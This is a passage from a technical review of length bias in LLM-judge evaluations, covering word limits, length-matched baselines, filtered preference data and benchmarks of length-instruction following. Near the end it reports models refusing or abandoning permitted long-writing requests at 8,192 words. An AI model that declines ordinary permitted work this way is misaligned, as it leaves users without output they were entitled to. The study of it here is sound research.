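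The limit brought the models' average lengths closer together. Without it, they ranged from 219 to 324 words, a difference of 105. With it, they ranged from 145 to 187, a difference of 42. These averages include responses over the limit, which lose automatically, so part of the remaining difference comes from responses the judge never compared. GPT-4 Turbo's average of 187 words, for instance, includes the half of its responses that were too long. The differences among compliant responses may be smaller than 42 words, but a maximum doesn't eliminate them.

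The baseline is exactly as long as the limit, so in every comparison the judge sees, the tested response is never longer than the baseline. A judge that favours longer responses will therefore favour the baseline. The judge also isn't told the limit, so it may mark a response down for omitting details that the model cut to stay safely within it, which most disadvantages models that leave the widest margin.

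A developer can therefore still gain by tuning length, but now has to weigh two effects. Longer answers may please the judge, while aiming closer to the limit causes more violations. Take a model with these invented results:

| Length aimed for, as a share of the limit | Violation rate | Compliant win rate | Length-instructed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 40% | 39.6% |
| 90% | 8% | 45% | 41.4% |
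| 100% | 45% | 48% | 26.4% |

The developer would choose 90%. A model that controls its length more precisely could aim closer to the limit, and would benefit from both fewer violations and fuller answers. This leaves much less room to gain from length than an ordinary comparison does, where nothing stops a model from writing twice as much.

It is uncertain how much the judge rewards a fuller answer under a limit. Results for the instruct version of Llama 3 8B offer a rough check. On AlpacaEval-LI, the model averaged 161 words after LIFT training and 143 after ordinary preference training. The LIFT version exceeded the limit less often, but its compliant win rate was slightly lower, at 26.4% against 27.0%. On MT-Bench-LI, the LIFT version wrote 15 more words on average and had a higher compliant win rate, at 29.5% against 25.4%. The two kinds of training may also have changed the content,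 so neither result isolates the effect of length. A cleaner test would ask one model for answers at 70%, 85% and 100% of the limit, leave the baseline and the enforced limit unchanged, and compare the compliant win rates.

Requiring an exact word count would prevent the differences in length that a maximum allows, but few models could meet it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, asked six models for news summaries with an exact number of words. With the instruction alone, the models hit the number in 3.2% to 15.7% of cases. If missing it meant an automatic loss, nearly every response would lose and the judge would have almost nothing to compare. A range such as 150 to 180 words is more practical. It limits the difference between two compliant responses to 30 words, though models can then fail by writing too little as well as too much.

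A minimum word count alone would not help. Cai and colleagues extended AlpacaEval-LI with prompts that ask for a certain number of words "or more". These prompts test whether a model can follow an instruction to write at length, but they set no maximum, so a model can still benefit from length bias by writing more.

### Alternatives to an automatic loss

A response over the limit loses automatically, whether it is one word too long or 100. Gu and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval-LI, and their figures imply how large the violations were. GPT-4 exceeded the limit in 62.8% of its responses and was 21.4 words over on average, counting responses within the limit as zero, so its average violation was about 34 words. For GPT-3.5, the average was about 14 words. Most limits were between 50 and 300 words, so many of these responses were only slightly too long.

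A graded penalty would treat small overruns more gently. The evaluator might subtract one percentage point from the judge's win probability for each percent by which a response exceeds the limit. But a response can still gain by exceeding it. If running 10% over raises the win probability from 0.50 to 0.65, the penalty lowers it only to 0.55, a net gain of 0.05. To prevent this, the penalty has to be steeper than the judge's reward for length, which differs between judges and tasks. A small tolerance followed by an automatic loss avoids the problem, although in practice it only raises the limit.

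Graded scores are already common in studies that measure only how well models follow length instructions. *LARFT* (2026), one such study, uses two. One is the average relative deviation from the target length, which comes from *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark that found models of its time generally unreliable at following length instructions. The other comes from a benchmark for long-form writing and penalizes responses that are too short more heavily than those that are too long. This suits a request for a 5,000-word report, but it would be the wrong remedy for length bias because it is more lenient towards extra words.

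Regeneration avoids the penalty by letting the model try again. Gu and colleagues tell the model how many words its answer had and how many to remove, and repeat this until the answer fits or the attempts run out. The model also compares each new version with the previous one, and the result influences which one is kept. On the two benchmarks they tested, 98.6% to 100% of the final responses were within the limit.

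These results also provide a check on the compliant win rate, W / (1 − V). If the compliant responses from the first attempt were representative, their win rate should be close to the win rate after regeneration, when almost every response complies.

| Benchmark and model | Compliant at first attempt | Win rate at first attempt | W / (1 − V) at first attempt | Win rate after regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
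| AlpacaEval-LI, Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| AlpacaEval-LI, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 71.6% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| AlpacaEval-LI, GPT-3.5 | 91.5% | 57.0% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| AlpacaEval-LI, GPT-4 | 37.2% | 30.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% |
| MT-Bench-LI, Llama 3 8B | 78.8% | 41.1% | 52.2% | 42.1% |
| MT-Bench-LI, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 35.2% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| MT-Bench-LI, GPT-3.5 | 87.9% | 24.6% | 28.0% | 27.3% |
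| MT-Bench-LI, GPT-4 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 63.7% |

In five of the eight rows, the two figures are within 3 points of each other. This agreement is limited support for the estimate, because a model that complied more than 90% of the time at first had little room to deviate. Llama 3 8B on MT-Bench-LI ended 10 points below the estimate W / (1 − V), and GPT-4 ended 11 and 14 points above it in two rows. The estimate was furthest off for GPT-4, the model with the most violations, which is the case where an evaluator most needs it to be accurate.

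The GPT-4 figures are hard to accept, however. If the responses that complied at first stayed unchanged, they won 81% of their comparisons on AlpacaEval-LI, and the regenerated ones must have won nearly 100%. Choosing the better of several versions can explain part of that difference, but hardly all of it. The paper also reports that GPT-4 needed 0.4 extra attempts on average, which is impossible if 62.8% of its first responses were too long and each needed at least one more attempt. Perhaps the two experiments used different versions of GPT-4 or different settings.

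The win rates aren't comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues either. Llama 3 8B has a win rate of 76.5% here and 22.5% in their results, at almost the same violation rate, so the baseline or the judge must have differed.

Regeneration also changes what the win rate measures, from the model's first answer to the output of a model combined with a word counter and a retry loop. This is the relevant measure for a company that would run such a loop anyway. To compare models, the evaluator should give every model the same number of attempts and keep the first response within the limit instead of the best one. Otherwise a model that needs more attempts also gets more chances to improve its answer.

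The remaining alternative is to report obedience and quality separately. Some benchmarks, such as IFBench, measure only obedience. According to the research institute Ai2, IFBench requires a model to follow several rules in one response, including minimum word counts. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports both obedience and quality, using MT-Bench-LI questions with exact target lengths. Across eleven models, those that hit the exact length most often tended to lose quality, a trade-off that a single score would have hidden.

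Cai and colleagues report three numbers for each model: how often it meets the limit, and how often its answer is better with and without a limit in the prompt. The last number can show whether training a model to obey limits has made its ordinary answers worse. With their extension of LIFT, quality on ordinary prompts fell for three of the four models and rose for the other. But the answers also became much shorter, so a judge's bias toward longer answers could account for some of the decline.

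Reporting V and q separately gives readers more information than reporting only the combined score, W. Readers can calculate W by multiplying q by 1 − V, but they can't recover V or q from W alone. Benchmark designers may still prefer W because it produces a single ranking, which separate reporting doesn't.

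## What is learned by comparing only responses of similar length?

With length-matched pairs, an evaluator can compare responses of similar length without truncating them or stating a length limit in the prompt. The evaluator can build these pairs in three ways: prepare baselines of several lengths and pick one close in length to each tested response, sample both responses from one model, or filter existing human preference data for pairs of similar length. In practice, the lengths often match only loosely, and sometimes only on average.

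### A baseline for each length band

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* introduces AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five baselines instead of one. The researchers had the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions five times, asking for 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The tested model answers without a length limit. The same version of GPT-4 Turbo then judges each response against the baseline for that prompt whose requested range includes the response's word count. For example, it compares a 270-word response with the 200–400-word baseline.

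The researchers also compared each new baseline with AlpacaEval's usual one. The same model wrote all the baselines, so the differences come from the requested length.

| Baseline | Average words | Win rate against the usual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Usual AlpacaEval baseline | 364 | 50.0% |
| 0–200 words | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 71.2% |
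| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 67.0% |

A baseline written to a prescribed length might be worse than one the model writes freely. The loss of quality seems small near the model's natural length. The 200–400-word baseline is almost as long as the usual one and wins 47.3% of comparisons, a shortfall from 50% that chance could explain with 805 prompts. The loss is clearer at the top of the range, where the longest baseline wins less often than the second-longest despite having 205 more words. Many AlpacaEval instructions don't need 800 words, and GPT-4 Turbo probably padded its answers to reach that length. A model that rambles for 900 words is therefore compared with a baseline that also rambles because it was told to write a long answer.

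### Desirability and information mass

The case for AdapAlpaca rests on a theory of why long responses win. The paper splits the quality Q that a judge e sees in a response z to an instruction x into two parts:

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

Desirability (D) is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass (H) is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, and it grows with length. On this theory, length helps a response win only by adding information mass, and comparing responses within one length band keeps a model from gaining information mass simply by writing more.

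Two experiments support the theory. The first changed desirability while keeping entropy about the same. Biased, contradictory, illogical and toxic answers all lost to GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones. Answers full of tangents also lost, as did the ordinary answer pasted three times in a row, despite its extra length. In the second experiment, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers. The detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often.

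The evidence is weaker than it looks. The second experiment can't separate length from information, because detailed answers have more of both. Pasting an answer three times does separate them, but the judge may mark it down for the repetition, as with the echo that Remeli and Hardt tested. Neither experiment tests fluent elaboration that adds no facts, which some judges preferred in Soumik's expansion pairs. The result also depends on the judge. The tripled answers won far more often when the small Llama 3 8B replaced GPT-4 Turbo.

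One problem with the formula is that it adds a probability to an entropy without specifying how much each counts. The two parts also overlap, because a judge may accept an answer more readily when it is complete. And the paper defines desirability as independent of length, yet attributes the weak results of the 800–1,000-word baseline to excessive length making it less desirable. AdapAlpaca doesn't depend on this theory, however. Comparing answers of equal length removes the advantage of longer ones even if judges reward length itself, whether or not it adds information.

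### What people preferred

To test AdapAlpaca, the researchers asked 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry to compare responses as the judge did. They split the 805 pairs into eight parts and assigned five people to each. Three models answered under three prompts. The concise prompt asked for only the most important points, the detailed prompt for all relevant aspects, and the enhanced prompt for an answer that was detailed, relevant and logical. The table gives win rates in percent.

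| Model and prompt | People, usual baseline | Judge, usual baseline | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.70 | 70.16 | 58.88 | 57.81 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.67 | 11.10 | 7.24 | 6.10 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.12 | 50.80 | 41.99 | 42.98 |
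| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.48 | 56.50 | 51.63 | 50.89 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.24 | 13.20 | 8.56 | 7.40 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.52 | 42.70 | 39.97 | 38.92 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.61 | 48.87 | 43.18 | 44.01 |

For GPT-4 Turbo's answers, the judge's win rates differed from the human ones by 3.5 to 5.2 points with the usual baseline and by about 1 point with the matched one. Across all nine rows, the average gap fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. Matching also changed the comparison for people. They chose GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers over the usual baseline in 10.81% of comparisons and over the matched baseline in 29.56%, so they too favoured the fuller baseline answers.

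The paper's explanation fits the direction of the gaps less well. If the judge favoured length more than people did, it should have rated the concise answers lower than people did. With the usual baseline, it rated them higher for all three models, by 4.0 to 5.4 points. Length bias can explain why the judge overrated GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers, but not why it overrated the concise ones. Something else about the usual baseline must have made the judge's ratings differ from people's, and the matched baselines happened to remove that too.

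Similar win rates also don't show that the judge and the people agreed on individual prompts. If people prefer a model's response on 30 of 100 prompts and the judge prefers it on a different 30, both win rates are 30%, but the judge and the people disagree on 60 prompts. A table showing agreement on each prompt would be stronger evidence.

GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers had a win rate below 30% against length-matched answers from the same model, though a rate near 50% would have been unsurprising if the lengths had really been equal. One likely reason is that the lowest band is wide enough to match a 20-word answer with a 180-word one. Another is that a model told to give only the crucial points may leave out more than a model told to stay under 200 words. The other two models' concise answers gained almost nothing from matching, and Qwen's did slightly worse. The paper doesn't explain these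 results, which are surprising because the 0–200-word baseline is generally much easier to beat than the usual one.

### How much of a training gain is length?

The researchers then used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Models tend to write more after DPO, so a higher win rate might reflect longer responses. They compared the TÜLU 2 models, a family of open models from 2023, before and after DPO.

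| Model size (parameters) | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain with usual baseline | Gain with matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 and 283 | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13 billion | 193 and 277 | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 184 and 267 | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

For the largest model, the win rate rose from 7.34% to 15.67% with the usual baseline and from 10.94% to 17.90% with the length-matched baseline. The gain with the matched baseline was about 84% as large as the gain with the usual one, compared with 68% for the smallest model. The paper concludes that DPO improved the responses and that their extra length inflated the measured gain.

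The first half of that conclusion is sound. The size of the inflation is less certain, because the model was compared with different baselines before and after training. At 70 billion parameters, the average response grew from 184 words to 267, so DPO probably moved many responses from the lowest length band into the next one. The baseline for that band is much stronger, with a win rate of 47.3% against the usual baseline, compared with 20.7% for the shorter baseline. The matched gain therefore subtracts a score against a weak baseline from a score against a stronger one. Part of the stronger baseline's advantage comes from its length, which matching is supposed to offset, but part may come from the additional content that its length allows.

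The same problem affects any ranking of models by AdapAlpaca win rate, because a terse model and a wordy one can both score 40% without being compared against any of the same reference responses. An evaluator could report a separate win rate for each length band and compare two models only on prompts where their responses fall into the same band, though this leaves fewer comparisons.

Fixed length bands also give developers who know the boundaries a reason to aim just below one. A 199-word response is compared with a baseline from a group that averages 146 words, while a 201-word response is compared with one from a group that averages 355.

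Even when responses match perfectly in length, comparing them cannot detect that an answer is poor because it is long. The paper illustrates AdapAlpaca with a request to decide whether a tweet is offensive. A model's answer was poor because it ran to nearly 600 words. The judge preferred it to the usual, much shorter baseline, while people preferred the baseline. The judge and the people agreed once the baseline was matched in length, and so also very long. The paper presents this as better alignment, but the agreement came from removing the short answer that people had preferred.

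### Two responses from one model

Two responses from the same model tend to have similar lengths and styles, even without any selection for length. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this to test judges in *JudgeBench*. They took difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and checked which were correct. When a question had both correct and wrong responses, they paired one of each. A judge then had to pick the correct response in each of 350 pairs, seeing every pair in both orders.

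JudgeBench's correct responses average 562.29 tokens and its wrong ones 561.16. Tan and colleagues take this small difference as evidence that the design mitigates length bias. Correct responses are barely longer on average, but that doesn't prove that each pair is matched. Suppose the correct response is 50 tokens longer in three pairs and 150 tokens shorter in a fourth. The averages are identical, yet a judge that always picks the longer response is right three times out of four. The averages could also be this close if every pair contained one very long and one very short response, with either equally likely to be correct. A judge with a strong length bias would then score near 50%, even if it could reason well.

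The distribution of the length ratio within pairs would show how closely the responses are matched, and the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response would show how well length still predicts which one is preferred.

Another drawback of sampling from one model is that it excludes questions the model always or never answers correctly. Of 1,400 general knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave both correct and wrong responses to only 347. The remaining pairs are especially hard for the model that wrote them to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of pairs built from its own responses.

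An evaluator can use pairs of responses from one model to compare judges, but not to compare models. To compare two models on responses of similar length, the evaluator could sample perhaps ten responses per prompt from each and pair the two closest in length. This keeps more prompts than sampling one response from each would, but if one model usually writes more than the other, the evaluator ends up comparing that model's unusually short responses with the other's unusually long ones.

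### Filtering human preferences

Existing human preferences are useful because people have already chosen between the responses, but researchers then have to account for length by filtering the pairs. Two collections of creative writing, LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench, filter for length in very different ways.

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from a Reddit forum where users write in response to a prompt and vote for the stories they like. They kept stories of at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens with at least 10 votes. Within each pair, the votes had to differ by at least 25%, and the story with more votes had to be the newer one, so that it couldn't have won by being online longer. The preferred story was longer in 65.25% of the resulting pairs.

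To correct this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by length difference into a histogram with 100 bars and removed pairs until it was symmetric. For every pair in which the winner is about 300 words longer, there is now one in which the winner is about 300 words shorter. The two stories in a pair may still differ greatly in length, but always picking the longer one is right only about half the time. Balancing also affected training. A small reward model trained on pairs without the length filter strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy on the balanced test set levelled off at 70%.

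However, this filter selects pairs partly by which story won. At most 34.75% of the original pairs had a shorter winner, so a symmetric set can contain at most 69.5% of the pairs, and the filter mainly removes pairs where the longer story won. Some of those stories may have won because their length allowed a better plot. In the symmetric set, length no longer predicts the winner even if longer stories are better on average, and a judge that correctly prefers fuller stories scores no higher overall for doing so. A filter that keeps only pairs of similar length, whichever story won, avoids this problem but loses the variety of lengths that Fein and colleagues wanted to keep.

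*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1,800 English and Chinese response pairs in WritingPreferenceBench as length-matched. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and trained annotators scored them from 0 to 3. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair had no confounding factor "such as significant length disparities". The description doesn't define "significant".

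The paper's own statistics contradict the label. In English, the preferred responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. In Chinese, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words in English and 1,341 and 1,219 in Chinese, so some very long preferred responses account for much of the difference. Ying and colleagues interpret the greater spread of lengths among the preferred responses as a sign that good creative writing comes in many lengths. That may be true, but the difference in length could also help a judge identify the preferred response.

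This matters for the paper's main finding, that most reward models do little better than chance once grammar, facts and length no longer reveal the answer. The conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, so they apparently didn't benefit much from the winners being longer, and the finding may well hold for them. The best model, which writes out its reasoning first, reached 81.8% in English, but the published figures don't rule out that length helped it.

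### Crossing lengths instead of matching them

A matched set can show how well a judge does when it can't use length as a cue, but not how easily length misleads it. Measuring that requires varying length on purpose, as *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does for reward models. It contains a correct and a wrong response to each of 1,327 prompts on general facts, safety, mathematics and programming, with three versions of each response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting. It compares each correct version with each wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

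In three of the nine comparisons, both responses have the same style ("normal"). In another three the correct response is more elaborate ("easy"), and in the last three the wrong response is more elaborate ("hard"). Each score is the average accuracy over three comparisons. In the 2024 results, the reward model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 74.7% on normal comparisons, 89.0% on easy ones and 46.6% on hard ones. A matched set would have given only the 74.7% and missed the 42-point gap between easy and hard comparisons. Another model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%).

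The easy and hard scores combine length with formatting, so an evaluator interested in length alone should look only at the comparisons between concise and detailed plain text. Even the same-style comparisons aren't perfectly matched in length. On the factual prompts, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351.

An evaluator could use the same layout to compare two models by asking each for a 100-word and a 300-word answer. Comparing answers of the same length would show which model is better at that length, and comparing one model's 100-word answer with the other's 300-word answer, in both directions, would show how much the judge favors an extra 200 words. This requires four comparisons per prompt instead of one.

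### Which prompts survive the match

Filtering by length can change the mix of prompts. Suppose model A writes 150 words and model B 300 on 70 open-ended prompts, while both write about 60 words on 30 narrow factual ones. If B would win 60% of the open-ended comparisons at equal length and 40% of the factual ones, its win rate over all prompts would be

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54%

Keeping only pairs of similar length discards all the open-ended prompts and leaves the stronger model with a win rate of 40%. The weaker model therefore appears better, although every remaining comparison was fair.

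Keeping only pairs of similar length also selects among responses to the same type of prompt. If B's responses are usually longer because they contain more information, the kept pairs are those where B gave unusually little information or A gave unusually much. Evaluators can at least detect such shifts by reporting the share of pairs they kept and comparing the topics and difficulty of the kept prompts with those of the full set. They can also weight the kept pairs so that each type of prompt counts as much as it did originally, but weighting can't restore a type that has no pairs left.

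AdapAlpaca loses few prompts because it has a baseline response to each prompt in every length band, so only responses over 1,000 words go unmatched. However, the baseline it uses changes with the length of the response being judged. Filtering for pairs of similar length compares the two models' original responses, but only on the prompts where those responses are similar in length.

### How close a match has to be

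In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a judge and tested it on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They grouped the pairs by the relative length of the two responses, and length bias seemed to become influential once the bad response was more than roughly twice as long as the good one. For their own test of other biases, they therefore edited the pairs by hand until neither response was twice as long as the other.

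By that standard, most of AdapAlpaca's bands are narrow enough. The largest possible ratio is 2.0 in the 200–400-word band, 1.5 in the next and 1.25 in the highest. The exception is the lowest band, where the ratio has no upper limit. Bands of equal width are a poor design because 100 extra words triple the length of a 50-word answer but barely lengthen a 900-word one. Five bands that each double in size (25–50, 50–100, 100–200, 200–400 and 400–800 words) would keep every ratio at or below 2. Keeping it below 1.25 over the same range would take 16 bands, and therefore 16 baselines for every prompt.

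A length ratio of 2 isn't a safe limit for every comparison, though. It comes from one small judge and from pairs with a clearly better response, where length has to outweigh a serious error to change the verdict. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a much smaller difference in length may be enough. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave a correct 24-word description of Schrödinger's cat 4.48 points and a version with one wrong word 4.47. Adding a seven-word closing phrase to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, although it was then only 1.3 times as long as the correct one.

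Comparisons between leading models are often this close, so an evaluator should test the length tolerance instead of assuming it. One can calculate the win rate from pairs in which the longer response is at most 2 times the length of the shorter, then 1.5 times, then 1.2. If the win rate barely changes, the remaining length differences probably don't matter. If it does change, either length was still influencing the judge or the stricter filter has kept a different kind of prompt. Generating new responses that are closer in length for the same prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

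## Do models obey the length they are given?

A word limit makes two responses comparable only if the models keep to it. On AlpacaEval-LI, where a response over the limit loses automatically, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time. On LIFEBench, a 2025 benchmark that measures only length, most models score above 90 out of 100 when the prompt sets a maximum. These results are compatible because the benchmarks differ in how they set limits and count small overruns.

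### How LIFEBench scores a response

*LIFEBench* starts from 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. There are 120 open questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 requests to summarize a document of 10,000 to 15,000 words. Each task appears with ten lengths, which double from 16 to 8,192 words, and each length appears with three instructions, which require a response "equal to", "at most" or "at least" that length. This gives 10,800 prompts. For Chinese text, the unit is the character instead of the word.

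Length Deviation (LD) is the relative distance from the stated length:

LD = (actual length − stated length) / stated length

A 220-word response to a request for 200 words has an LD of 0.1, and a 180-word response has an LD of −0.1. These two would average to zero, as if the model had hit the target both times. Length Score (LS) avoids this by turning each deviation into a number between 0 and 100. For "equal to",

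LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the response is too short

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long or exactly right

The 220-word response scores 100 × e^(−0.2), or about 82, and the 180-word response scores 100 × e^(−0.5), or about 61. The formula penalizes long responses less because a user can delete extra words more easily than add missing ones.

For "at most" instructions, any response within the limit scores 100, and a response over the limit loses points by the same formula as before. If the maximum is 200 words, a 220-word response scores 82, whereas on AlpacaEval-LI it would automatically lose. For "at least" instructions, only responses that are too short lose points.

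The appendix gives a score of 22.3 for a response that is 50% too long, but the formula gives 36.8. A constant of 3 for long responses, instead of 2, would produce the lower figure, and would also give the 220-word response a score of 74. The published results suggest that the constant is 2, because on "at most" prompts the models' average scores never fall by more than about two points for each percentage point of average overrun, which is the most that a constant of 2 allows.

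### Results for the models of early 2025

When the prompt asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models in *LIFEBench* had an average score below 60. If all of a model's responses missed by the same proportion, a score of 60 would mean they were about 10% too short or 26% too long. The table shows how the scores of five models changed with the requested length.

| Model | 16 words | 128 words | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words | Average over all ten lengths |
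|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 67.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 62.6 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |

Nine models scored above 40 at 4,096 words, the second-longest length. None did at 8,192 words, the longest, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 39.4.

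The other two instructions were easier. On "at most", 19 of the 26 models averaged above 90. On "at least", only six did, because most models met minimums of up to 512 words but fell far short of the longest ones.

Pooling the English and Chinese results hides some large differences. When GPT-4o had to write exactly 128 words, its responses were on average 2% too short in English and 34% too long in Chinese. Most of the other models also wrote longer responses in Chinese than in English, so an evaluator can't assume that a model that obeys a limit in one language will obey it in another.

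The ability to follow length instructions is also partly separate from general quality. DeepSeek-R1 was rated higher than o3-mini on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, but it scored 47.7 on exact length, compared with 75.4 for o3-mini.

All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier. The models of 2026 are much more capable in general and may follow length limits more closely, but these scores can't establish that. An evaluator who plans to use a limit with current models should first measure how often they violate it on a sample of the intended prompts.

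### Why a high score can hide many violations

Graded scoring explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks. Suppose model A exceeds the limit in half of its responses, each time by 5%. Model B exceeds it in only 5% of its responses, but those are twice as long as allowed. Their average Length Scores are nearly the same, 95.2 for A and 95.7 for B, but their violation rates are 50% and 5%. If a violation means an automatic loss, A loses half its comparisons on length alone.

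GPT-4o may follow a similar pattern. With a maximum of 256 words, it scored 91.6 on LIFEBench and exceeded the limit by an average of 5%, counting responses within the limit as zero. A model that exceeded the limit by 10% in half of its responses would have the same average overrun and score 90.9. Fewer but larger overruns could also produce similar results, so the score alone doesn't show how often GPT-4o exceeded the limit.

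The limits themselves account for another part of the gap. AlpacaEval-LI takes each limit from the shortest of three models' answers to the same prompt, so most models have to write less than they otherwise would. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that 77.8% of GPT-4o's responses exceeded the benchmark's limit when the prompt didn't include it, and 39.0% did when it was included. For Llama 3 70B, the share fell from 84.2% to 10.2%. Both models responded to the instruction, but GPT-4o often didn't shorten its answer enough.

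LIFEBench uses the same ten lengths for every task, and many of them are far above what a model would write without a limit. A maximum of 1,024 words hardly restricts a model that normally answers in 280. GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 on "at most" for every limit from 1,024 words up, and these four limits make up 40% of its average. Its scores were lowest at 128, 256 and 512 words (89.2, 91.6 and 94.5), and the first two are within the usual range of AlpacaEval-LI.

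The AlpacaEval-LI figures are therefore the better guide for an evaluator who wants to shorten responses, because a limit that doesn't change what the models write can't remove length bias. The LIFEBench figures are more relevant to a generous limit meant to catch only extreme cases.

### Models keep poor track of their own length

Language models have no built-in word counter, but a requested length does affect when they stop. *LIFEBench* measured the probability that four open models assigned to the token that ends a response. For two of them, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, this probability fell steadily as the requested length rose to 2,048 words and the responses grew longer. At the longest lengths, this pattern no longer held in any of the four models. A model can thus distinguish a request for 256 words from one for 2,048 without keeping an exact count of the words it has written.

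To test how accurately models track the length of their own responses, the researchers asked them to end each response with its actual word count. Most models wrote too much when the requested length was short and too little when it was long. The counts they reported were closer to the requested length than to the actual one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its response was a different length. The models with more accurate counts, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also followed length instructions better.

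This comparison has two weaknesses. The requested length is in the prompt, so a model can copy it instead of estimating. And stronger models may be better at both counting and following instructions, without one causing the other.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested how well models estimate the length of a text separately from having them write it. They had three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, summarize US government reports in 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked for its length. For all three models, the average error grew with the length of the summary. Some of that growth is expected, because a 10% error is 10 tokens in a 100-token text and 40 tokens in a 400-token text.

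Their result for Llama is more informative because it compares one model with itself. Llama estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts, and its summaries missed the target by an average of 33 words when it was set in words and 109 tokens when it was set in tokens. General ability can't explain this difference, which supports the idea that a model needs to track length to control it. But this is only one model, and training data probably contain many more requests for word counts than token counts, which could improve estimation and control separately.

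### Long inputs and formatting

Summarization was the weakest task for 19 of the 26 models in *LIFEBench*. *LIFEBench* tested whether the long documents were responsible by cutting the same texts to three lengths (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000) and asking the models to continue them. For 21 models, the Length Score fell as the input grew, by up to 13.6 points.

The appendix's conclusion that longer inputs help models follow length instructions seems to contradict this, but it concerns long outputs, for which a longer source provides more material. The breakdown by task fits this explanation, since summaries scored worse than other tasks at short lengths and held up better at long ones. A long document with a tight limit is therefore the combination most likely to cause violations in a comparison.

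When the prompt also required Markdown, all six models with published results scored 2.4 to 15.6 points lower at 128 words, even though formatting marks didn't count as words. At 512 words the effect was mixed, and one model gained 26.6 points.

### Stopping early and refusing

Scores collapse at 8,192 words because many models don't attempt the full text, not because they track length poorly. Some decline the request, while others say that the text would be too long and then offer an outline or an opening. The researchers found these responses by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". Such responses were negligible up to 1,024 words, but at 8,192 words they made up more than 10% of the total on average, and nearly half for o1-mini and o3-mini. They account for much of the drop in o3-mini's score from 66.9 at 4,096 words to 16.7 at 8,192.

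A search for fixed phrases misses responses that stop early without comment. Such stopping was common even in base models, which have had no training as assistants. When four of these models were given examples to imitate and asked for 8,192 words, their average responses ranged from 567 to 1,090 words. Refusals also occurred in all four, so later safety training can't be the only cause of refusals.

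This matters for comparisons of long reports or stories, where both texts may fall far short of a stated minimum length, and by different amounts. It doesn't matter much for comparisons of chat responses under a limit of a few hundred words.

### Drafting and counting before the answer

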